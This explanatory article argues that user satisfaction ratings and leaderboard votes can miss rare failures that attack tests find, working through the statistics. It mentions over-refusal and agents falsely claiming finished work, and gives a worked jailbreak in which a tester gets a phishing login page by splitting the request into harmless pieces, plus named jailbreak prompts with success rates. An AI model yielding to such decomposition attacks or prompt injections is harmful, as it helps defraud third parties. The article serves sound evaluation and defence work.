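# Why User Satisfaction Ratings Can Miss How Often AI Models Fail Under Attack

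## What satisfaction scores and attack tests measure

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a model's answers by asking users to rate them. A satisfaction score is the average of those ratings. Developers can also run an attack test, in which they hire people to try to make the model misbehave and count how often those people succeed. A model can have a high satisfaction score and still do badly on an attack test. People choosing a model often see only the satisfaction score, and they can easily mistake a high place on a popular leaderboard for a judgment of the whole product, including its safety.

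### From a user's opinion to a rating

The simplest satisfaction score comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. If users rate 10,000 answers and 8,800 of the ratings are thumbs up, the score is 88%. Surveys cover a longer stretch of use. A company might ask its customers every few months to rate their satisfaction from one to five, then average the replies. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of the model and compares the two groups' ratings or their behavior, such as whether they return the next day. Random assignment means both groups send roughly the same mix of requests, so a difference in the scores most likely comes from the model. With 10,000 ratings in each group, a rise from 88% to 89% is a little more than two standard errors, so a large service can detect small changes in what its users like.

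Blind pairwise voting is easier for raters than giving star ratings because they only choose the better of two answers, a judgment called a pairwise preference. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose this method because people disagree about what deserves four stars out of five. The Chatbot Arena website began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has since become a company and been renamed LMArena, then Arena.

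Visitors to Arena type their own requests because the site offers no ready-made questions. One request from the site's early records was for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the answer she prefers. If she cannot decide, she can keep chatting with the same pair. The 2024 version of the site also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". After she votes, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for her next request, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes are used for research instead.

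Her vote then joins all the others in a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every competitor i a strength b_i and supposes that the chance of i winning against j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Nobody observes the strengths directly, so software estimates them from the votes. It starts with a set of strengths and assigns each vote a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability those strengths gave to the actual result. If the current strengths give the first model a 59% chance, a vote for it adds 0.53 to the total penalty and a vote for its opponent adds 0.89. The software then adjusts the strengths to minimize the total. A tie counts as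 half a win and half a loss. Some pairs of models come up far more often than others, so the procedure in the 2024 paper also weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair.

The results look more familiar on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. To convert a strength into a rating R, one computes

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × b, or about 1000 + 173.7 × b

and the formula for a win becomes P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the change of scale "purely cosmetic", since it alters no prediction. They describe it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. That is right for strengths in powers of ten; for strengths in powers of e, as in the formula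 above, one has to divide by the natural logarithm of 10 as well, a step that Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* writes out.

Models several places apart near the top of the ranking can be close in voter preference. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the open code behind the leaderboards, includes a sample ranking from votes that the company released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points, an earlier preview of the same model came second with 1098, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1061. By the formula, voters would prefer the first-place model to the second 54% of the time and to the tenth 59% of the time.

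A Bradley–Terry rating (the score this fit gives each model) has no fixed zero. Adding the same amount to every model's strength changes no prediction, so a rating shows only how a model compares with the others on the list, not how good it is in absolute terms. The rating also depends on assumptions that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The comparisons have to be a fair sample, every model has to be connected to every other through some chain of matches, and preferences have to be transitive. Transitivity means that if voters favour A over B and B over C, they also favour A over C, even if A and C were never compared.

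Within those limits, the method works. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and that the requests were varied and hard enough to tell models apart. Live votes also avoid a weakness of fixed exams, whose questions can leak into training data. Satisfaction scores are a valid and direct way to find out which of two assistants a company's customers will prefer for their ordinary requests, and an attack test doesn't help with that.

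### From a harmful goal to a failure rate

An attack test checks whether an attacker can get a model to break its developer's rules. Most developers forbid their models to help with certain things, such as writing malware or planning violence, and to pass one person's private data to another. An adversarial failure occurs when a model does something that an attacker wants and these rules forbid. Some attackers use a jailbreak, a request worded to get help the model would normally refuse. Others use an indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the model will read for a user, such as a web page or an email, and hoping the model obeys them. A user who asked for a summary of that email may not know that anything went wrong.

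A tester might try to get a model to build a working web page that imitates a bank's login screen and collects passwords. She first asks for it outright, and the model refuses. Because the refusal mentions fraud, she tries again as a security trainer who needs the page for a staff exercise. The model offers general advice but no code. On the third try, she splits the job into harmless-looking pieces, asks for them one at a time, and gets the page. A judge, either a person or another model with written criteria, then reads each answer and decides whether it achieved the goal. The decision depends heavily on the criteria, since a lenient judge might count the general advice as a success, while a strict one would check that the page runs.

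The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, for a stated set of attacks, number of tries and judge. Suppose a team tests 50 harmful goals with ten attempts at each, and 40 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the goals. The success rate is 8% per attempt, or 40% per goal with ten tries allowed. Both figures are correct, so readers need all three details to compare one team's rate with another's.

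A model's answers to the same request can also vary, because models usually generate text partly at random. A model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour in a single answer. An attack success rate, by contrast, summarises results across many requests.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Careful testers therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how often the model refuses them. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Refusals can also lower an answer's user ratings or votes, and this drop is called the refusal penalty.

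### Two averages over different requests

Both measurements are averages, and a little notation shows where they part. Let D be the query distribution, the mix of requests from which a measurement is drawn. For a satisfaction score, D is whatever users happen to send:

satisfaction score = average of r(x, y), with request x drawn from D and y the model's answer

where r is the user's rating, for instance 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. The attack test has a list of goals in place of D:

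attack success rate = average of s(g) over the goals g on the list

where s(g) is 1 if at least one of k attempts achieved the goal in the judge's view, and 0 otherwise. (With k = 1 this is the rate for single attempts.) No distribution of ordinary requests appears in the second formula. The attacker writes the first request, reads the answer, and writes the next one in the light of it, so the requests depend on the very model under test. In a satisfaction score, most users are simply trying to get something done.

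| | Satisfaction score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the request | Users, for their own purposes | An attacker or tester, who adapts it to the model's earlier answers |
| Who judges the answer | The user who received it | A person or model applying the developer's rules or other written criteria |
| What is averaged | Ratings or votes over the requests users send | Successes over a chosen set of attempts or goals |
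| Who bears the harm of a bad answer | Mostly the user, who can rate it down | Often someone else, who may never see the answer |

A model can have 88% thumbs up and a 40% attack success rate in the same week, and both figures can be accurate. The thumbs-up rate is based on answers to thousands of people's daily requests, while the attack success rate is based on 50 goals that the testers picked because the rules forbid them.

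Prevalence, the share of real conversations in which a failure occurs, is a third quantity. It depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try, as well as on the model. Prevalence can be tiny while the attack success rate is high, so the 40% success rate doesn't mean that two in five real conversations will end badly.

How often a failure occurs also doesn't determine how much it matters. Tail risk is the harm from the rarest and worst outcomes. A standard measure of it in finance is expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases. If 99 conversations in 100 cost nothing and the last one costs $500, the average loss is $5, but the expected shortfall for the worst 1% is $500. A company that can absorb an average loss of $5 per conversation may still have to plan for the $500 losses.

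### Arena's place in the market

These distinctions matter more because satisfaction scores are used outside research papers. In 2025, Singh and colleagues described Arena as the "de facto standard" for comparing models, with great influence on the industry and the press. That September, Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and corporate buyers detailed analyses of how its users judge a model. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that by June 2026, annualized revenue had reached $100 million and users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

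Votes also shape models before release. Developers enter unreleased versions on LMArena under codenames and use the results to help decide what to release. LMArena has told its users that their preferences have already changed how developers train models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta alone in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and objected that a developer who can test many versions and publish only the best score will end up with an inflated one. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069 points, with four other models ranked in between. The gap is well within the margin of error, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from that noise. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new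 votes come in. Most of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. On either figure, the shift in win rate is under three percentage points. Both sides assume that developers care about a difference of a few places in the ranking.

Buyers can go wrong if they treat Arena's ranking as a measure of security. A bank that wants a model to answer customers' emails can learn from Arena which one people will probably like best, but it needs an attack test to find out whether a stranger can plant an instruction in one of those emails and get at another customer's account details. Arena has begun to measure more than preference. Alongside the October funding, it released an Alignment Index, which covers problems that can occur without an attacker. According to IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*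 (2026), the index checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they have not done.

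## How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the new version recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine in one conversation in 10,000, which the old version never did. Suppose also that every user who gets this advice gives the new version a thumbs down but would have given the old one a thumbs up. If 90% of ratings were positive before the update, 89.99% are positive after it.

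Each affected conversation changes at most one rating, so a dangerous answer can lower the thumbs-up rate no more than a rude one can. A fault that occurs in a share q of conversations can lower the rate by at most q, however much it harms the people involved. Most real faults lower it by less, because some affected users would have given a thumbs-down anyway and others don't notice the mistake.

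### How many ratings it takes to notice

Even when nobody changes the model, the score moves a little from one sample to the next, because different people happen to rate. The standard error measures this movement. For a share p among n independent ratings, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 90% of ratings are normally thumbs up, the standard error for 100,000 ratings is about 0.095 percentage points, more than nine times the drop caused by the fault. That many ratings would normally include about 10,000 thumbs down, give or take about 95, and the fault adds ten more.

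To find the fall reliably, the company could run an A/B test. It first has to decide how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real fall. Common choices are 5% (the significance level) and 80% (the power). The number of ratings needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two thumbs-up rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For 90% against 89.99%, the answer is about 141 million ratings per group.

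The company could instead read randomly chosen conversations and count the dangerous ones. If the fault occurs at rate q, the chance that n conversations contain no case of it is (1 − q)^n. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to read 29,956 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure.

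| How often the fault occurs | Ratings per group needed to detect the fall in the score | Conversations to inspect for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 14,700 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1.4 million | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 141 million | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 14 billion | 299,572 |

When a fault becomes ten times rarer, detecting it by inspection takes ten times as many conversations, but detecting it from the average rating takes a hundred times as many ratings, because the formula for the number of ratings divides by the square of the drop in the average. An inspector counts only the fault, whereas the average also includes thousands of thumbs down for slow, dull or mistaken answers.

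The table makes inspection look easier than it is in one respect. One case is enough to show that a fault exists, but showing that a new version fails less often than an old one takes many more. Kaur calculates that testers need 4,670 prompts per model to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. For a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives about 471,000 conversations per version. Detecting the same improvement through the thumbs-up rate would take about 565 million ratings per version.

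A filter that searches for rare failures can also flag harmless conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 300 false alarms alongside the three or so real failures, and a person then has to sort them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

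OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. Even if every response to those messages had been bad before the update and users had rated them all down, a 65% cut would have raised the overall thumbs-up rate by only 0.0065 percentage points.

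### What a clean result proves

Often an inspector finds nothing. A clean result still limits how common the fault can be. If the fault occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

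p ≈ 3/n

If 30,000 conversations contain no failures, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. If it were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

Medicine has used the rule of three for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons apply it when they read that an operation has had no complications in a sample of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

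Kaur applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a widely cited safety test with 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would refuse all 520 in 59% of tests, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so in 95%. The test is much better at ruling out common failures. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails 1% of the time.

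The rule also applies to newer kinds of leaderboard, such as Arena's Alignment Index, which counts failures in agents' work instead of relying on votes. At the index's launch, Arena had compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model if they were evenly spread. A failure that never appeared in one model's sessions could still occur in as many as 1 in 1,100 sessions.

These bounds assume that trials are independent, but in AI tests they often aren't. Test writers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 30,000 prompts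 then gives as much information as about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, in an audit of AI developers' published results, that repeated tries at one task aren't independent trials. One developer reported many tries at a single task, while another counted tasks and allowed 30 tries at each, so a reader can't put both totals into the same formula. The paper also warns that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't state the number of trials or how the result was rounded. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0% to the nearest percent.

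The trials must also come from the same mix of requests that the conclusion covers. An attacker breaks this condition by reading each refusal and rewriting the request. Kaur counts a hundred such probes, each based on the answer to the last, as one trial. So 30,000 everyday conversations without a failure put an upper bound on how often ordinary users will meet the fault, but not on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

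The rule of three only covers a failure that somebody has defined in advance, such as a dangerous dose. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with types of failure that nobody has seen yet. Its bound uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once, because when that number is high, there are probably many more types to come. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic method in statistics, divides the same number by the sample size to estimate the chance that the next session brings a new type. If 12 types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, that chance is about 0.4%. For any one named type that hasn't appeared, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%.

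### The same fault in pairwise votes

Pairwise votes dilute a fault in much the same way. Take a model that would otherwise win half its battles on Arena, and suppose it always loses on one request in 1,000, which makes this fault ten times as common as the dangerous dose. It now wins 0.999 × 0.5, or 49.95%, of its battles. On the 400-point scale, the change in its rating is

400 × log₁₀(0.4995 / 0.5005) ≈ −0.35 points

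In mid-November 2026, the ten highest-rated models on Arena's text leaderboard had 95% confidence intervals of ±3 to ±10 points. The leader had 1526 points, ±10, from 4,273 votes. The narrowest intervals on the list were ±2 points, for models with about 125,000 to 154,000 votes each. The drop of 0.35 points is about a sixth of that margin. Arena also uses these intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. The fourth-place model's range was third to tenth, and a drop of 0.35 points would hardly change it.

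For evenly matched models, the interval is roughly ±681/√n points, where n is the number of votes. This gives ±10.4 for the leader and ±1.9 for a model with 125,000 votes, close to the published figures. A single model would need about 3.8 million votes to narrow the interval to ±0.35 points.

Matching the old version against the new one in every battle would detect the drop with the fewest votes. At 5% significance and 80% power, that test needs about 7.8 million votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena listed 9,241,799 text votes across all 427 of its models. For a fault in one request in 10,000, the same test needs 785 million votes.

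A safety improvement can be just as hard to find in a preference test. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. In tests that simulated high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 52% when the danger was to other people and by 39% when it was suicide or self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. OpenAI ran the everyday comparison to check that ordinary answers hadn't got worse, so this was a good result, but someone who saw only the preference test would have concluded that the update made no difference.

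### A vote does not record how bad the answer was

Pairwise voting counts a losing answer as one loss whether it was mediocre or terrible, so the severity of a rare failure does nothing to offset dilution. Suppose two models each have 1,000 battles against equal opponents and lose 500. The first model's losing answers were all dull. The second lost 499 battles because it was dull and one because it recommended a fatal dose. Both models get the same rating because the Bradley–Terry fit uses only the names of the winners and losers.

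Very bad answers lose more consistently. If a dull answer loses 70% of the time and a dangerous one loses every time, many votes on the same request would show part of the difference. But an answer can't do worse than lose every vote, so one that everybody rejects because it is gibberish gets the same result as one that everybody rejects because it could kill someone. Star ratings have a similar limit. If a model that otherwise gets five stars gives a one-star answer once in 10,000 times, its average falls by only 0.0004 stars, however dangerous that answer is.

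*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. Ordinal data records which of two answers was better, but not by how much. The paper shows that no method using only ordinal data can pick the best model in every case, however many votes it has. This is because the same votes can fit several sets of priorities, and the best model depends on which set is the true one.

The paper's example includes a medical prompt where a made-up answer would be especially harmful. In a simplified case, model A gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model B writes the better poem for two other requests, so B leads by two wins to one. Whether B is the better model depends on how much a wrong dose matters compared with two weaker poems, which the votes don't record. The theorem implies that collecting more votes can't supply this missing information about severity. It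 also covers the common methods that developers use to train models on people's preferences. It doesn't show that votes usually favour the wrong model, and for many everyday choices they probably favour the right one.

### Whether more ratings would help

Large platforms may collect far more than 100,000 ratings, even though users rate few answers. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. In a nine-week study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, reported in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If ChatGPT's users rated the same share, they would produce about 15 million ratings a day, and an A/B test with 141 million ratings per group would take about 19 days.

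For the very largest services, the reply is right about sampling error. But a company with a million messages a day would wait about 130 years. On a service the size of ChatGPT, a fault in one message in 10,000 would occur about 250,000 times a day. Safety tests are much smaller, typically using hundreds to thousands of requests, which is why Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures from small samples.

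Even a service with enough ratings still has to work out why its score changed. Roughly,

change in score = gain from improvements − loss from the fault + effect of changes in who asks, what they ask and who rates

More ratings give a more precise estimate of the left-hand side, but they don't separate the terms on the right. If the new version also writes clearer answers and satisfies one more user in 1,000, the score rises by 0.09 points despite the fault. Random assignment removes the last term, but it isolates the fault's effect only if the two versions are otherwise the same, and a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways.

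Companies that only watch the score from month to month have a harder time detecting the fault. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. Counting only those two kinds, the good share rose from 75% to more than 80%, a change at least 500 times as large as the effect of the fault. The ratio also varied by topic, from over 7 for self-expression (about 88% good) to 2.7 for technical help (about 73%). If seven conversations in 10,000 moved from self-expression to technical help, the average would fall by 0.01 points without any answer getting worse.

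Arena's scores can also change without any change to a model. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. These battles involve longer and harder requests, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the older votes. Arena also had to correct the new votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Each of these changes could easily shift a score by more than a third of a point.

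Survey researchers have run into the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each, one run through Facebook and one by the Census Bureau. Both overestimated vaccination, and because the samples were so large, their narrow confidence intervals almost never included the true figure. More responses reduce random error but not bias. For a thumbs-up rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points after 90,000 ratings. If ordinary drift is also about 0.1 points, collecting millions more ratings will barely improve a comparison between two months.

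*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that paper, argued that the Facebook survey's designers wanted to detect sudden changes, such as a local jump in symptoms, and needed a large sample to do it. Thumbs-up rates are also useful for detecting sudden changes. If an update breaks 2% of conversations overnight, the rate can drop by two percentage points, and the operators of a busy service will notice within hours.

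In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored conversations with an AI agent before and after an update. The average quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The average score for overall impression fell, which was a warning sign. But the researchers couldn't tell from the scores whether the update had introduced a new kind of failure or a recording defect had distorted the results.

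Splitting the ratings by topic helps more than collecting extra ones. Suppose the dangerous-dose fault occurs only in questions about medicines, which make up one conversation in 1,000. If the fault affects one in ten of those conversations, the score for that topic falls from 90% to 80%. Detecting this drop takes about 200 medicine ratings per group, which means collecting about 200,000 ratings per group across all topics instead of 141 million. But the developer has to know which topic to watch. Someone who checks 1,000 topics at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms, and has to read the conversations to find out which alarm is real.

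## Which requests reach the raters

A chatbot's failure rate depends on what people ask it as well as on the model. Sorting requests into types separates the two:

overall failure rate = sum over types of (share of traffic × failure rate for that type)

Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic and succeed 20% of the time, while the model fails on 0.001% of all other requests. The total is

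0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00021, or 0.021%

which is one failure in about 4,800 requests. If attacks grow to 1% of traffic, the total becomes

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0020, or 0.20%

or one in about 500, although nobody has changed the model. The rate can even rise while the model improves. If an update halves the attackers' success to 10% in the same month that attacks grow tenfold, the overall rate is 0.10%, nearly five times what it was before.

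Satisfaction scores follow the same formula, with the thumbs-up rate for each type in place of the failure rate. A score therefore depends on both the model and the query distribution.

The effect appears in real chat logs. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from the Chatbot Arena site and a related demo. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent, hateful and similar content. A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged something the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged something the model wrote. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

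| Model | Conversations | Share with an attempt | Successes per 100 attempts | Successes as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 85 | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 95 | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 54 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 6 | 0.2% |

Attempts on GPT-4 succeeded slightly more than half as often as attempts on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's overall rate was no lower because its users made twice as many attempts. With GPT-3.5's share of attempts, GPT-4's overall rate would have been about 0.7%. The two Vicuna models differ by a factor of eight in the last column, and nearly all of that gap comes from differences in their traffic.

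The kinds of attempts also differed between models. When Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same 50 jailbreak conversations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied at 34%. Fifty conversations give only a rough estimate, but the tie is a reason to be cautious about the gap between 54 and 30.

### What people ask in the public logs

Few companies publish their traffic, so most of what outsiders know about real requests comes from a handful of collections.

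*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people had made public through the share links of five chatbots. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* breaks down the requests that visitors to Arena voted on between April and July 2025.

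| Collection | Common requests | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Coding and software | 3.1% |
| WildChat | Creative writing 62%, analysis 14%, coding 7% | 6.1% |
| ShareChat | Seeking information 40%, technical help 12% | 2.9% |
| Arena, 2025 | Hard prompts 37%, coding 26%, creative writing 12% (categories overlap) | No such category |

The collections use different topic labels, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the labels alone can't explain the difference between WildChat's users and Arena's. People also use different products for different things. Yan and colleagues found that 63% of requests to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, were for information, compared with 34% for ChatGPT. The share of user messages that were flagged ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok.

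A flagged message is only a rough stand-in for an attack. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of flagged conversations had sexual content. The tool's categories wouldn't catch a polite request for a fake bank login page. It also misses some of what it is meant to catch, and Zheng and colleagues expected the true share of harmful conversations to be above the 5% they reported. Zhao and colleagues also ran a second tool, Detoxify. At least one tool flagged 10.5% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

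The mix of requests in a collection also depends on how people came to be in it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to probe and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that they tended to put their adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. A bank's customers probably send far fewer such prompts. ShareChat likely underrepresents them, since few people would publish a link to a conversation in which they asked for something illegal.

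Researchers may also remove harmful conversations before they release the data. The later and larger public version of WildChat has 3.20 million conversations, after its makers removed 1.54 million toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The removed conversations made up about a third of the full collection. A failure rate measured on the public version would therefore leave out most of the relevant requests. Researchers have to apply for access to the full version. Zheng and colleagues left unsafe conversations in their dataset so that others could study them.

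Arena's logs also contain harmful requests. Arena picked 735 of them from 180,000 real conversations for a test of AI agents in December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Because Arena selected these requests for a test, their number doesn't show what share of requests in its traffic are harmful.

### When reweighting works

A buyer whose requests differ from Arena's can often correct for the difference. She takes the result for each type of request and averages the results using her own shares:

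estimate for the buyer = sum over types of (buyer's share × rate measured for that type)

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on coding and 45% on everything else. If coding makes up 26% of requests, as on Arena, the model wins 48.9% of the time and rates about 8 points below its average opponent. A software company where 80% of requests concern code could reweight the same votes to match its own requests, and the model would then win 57% of the time and rate about 49 points above its average opponent.

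This works only if the model does about as well on the buyer's coding requests as on Arena's. That may not be true if Arena's visitors ask for small games and the buyer maintains old banking software. Finer categories help, but each gets fewer votes.

The sample also has to contain every type of request that the buyer will face. Statisticians call this overlap, or common support. Reweighting multiplies each rating by the buyer's share divided by the sample's share, and if the sample's share is zero, there is nothing to multiply. The text-only requests that visitors type into Arena's chat window don't include emails from strangers. Suppose a company expects 1% of its requests to involve an email with hidden instructions, and knows that the model fails on 0.001% of everything else. Without any data on such emails, all it can say is that the overall failure rate lies between

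0.99 × 0.001% ≈ 0.001% and 0.99 × 0.001% + 1% ≈ 1.001%

The upper figure is about a thousand times the lower one. An attack test with a few hundred such emails would narrow the range, but another million votes on ordinary requests would not.

Length limits also keep some requests from reaching raters. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that Arena accepted at most 12,000 characters per prompt, or around 2,000 English words. A law firm that pastes whole contracts into its prompts couldn't have found votes on requests like its own.

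A request type that is rare in the sample causes nearly as much trouble as one that is absent. If 5,000 ratings include five attacks, one of which succeeded, the measured attack success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. If attacks make up 1% of a company's traffic, then after reweighting they could add anywhere from 0.005% to 0.72% to the overall failure rate.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to estimate how refusals affect whether users keep chatting. His method compares risky requests that a model refused with similar ones that the same model answered, so he needed enough of both. He left 6 of his 19 model-dataset combinations out of the main results because they had too little data. One involved a Llama 2 model that had refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones for comparison.

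Arena now also ranks agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on live sessions with users, and it describes the range of tasks as "greatly expanded". An agent that reads web pages and files can encounter hidden instructions, so these sessions could supply some of the missing cases, but only as often as somebody has planted an attack in what the agent reads.

### Attackers change the mix

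Reweighting assumes that next month's failure rates and traffic shares will be similar to last month's. This is usually reasonable for coding questions, but less so for attacks, because attackers look for whatever works.

Suppose a model faces 20 kinds of attack, all equally common. If 19 never succeed and the other succeeds 20% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. Once attackers find out which kind works, they all switch to it, and the rate rises to 20% with the same model and the same number of attacks. The average over past attacks predicts what will happen if attackers keep choosing as they did before, but attackers who can search for what works will get closer to the highest success rate of any kind.

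Successful attacks also spread. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most common together appeared 9,845 times. "Do Anything Now", which had the most users (531), drew a flagged answer only 16% of the time, compared with 71% for "JailMommy", which had 45 users. OpenAI may have trained its models against "Do Anything Now" because it was so well known. But several of the other prompts, judging by their names, asked for sexual content, which the tools flag readily, so the success rates may not measure the same thing.

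Developers change the failure rates in turn. The share of flagged chatbot answers in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on June 27. Both factors in the formula can therefore change within weeks. A fixed set of attacks goes out of date for the same reason, and Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that tests whose attacks don't adapt give a false sense of security.

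### Developers can tune models to Arena's requests

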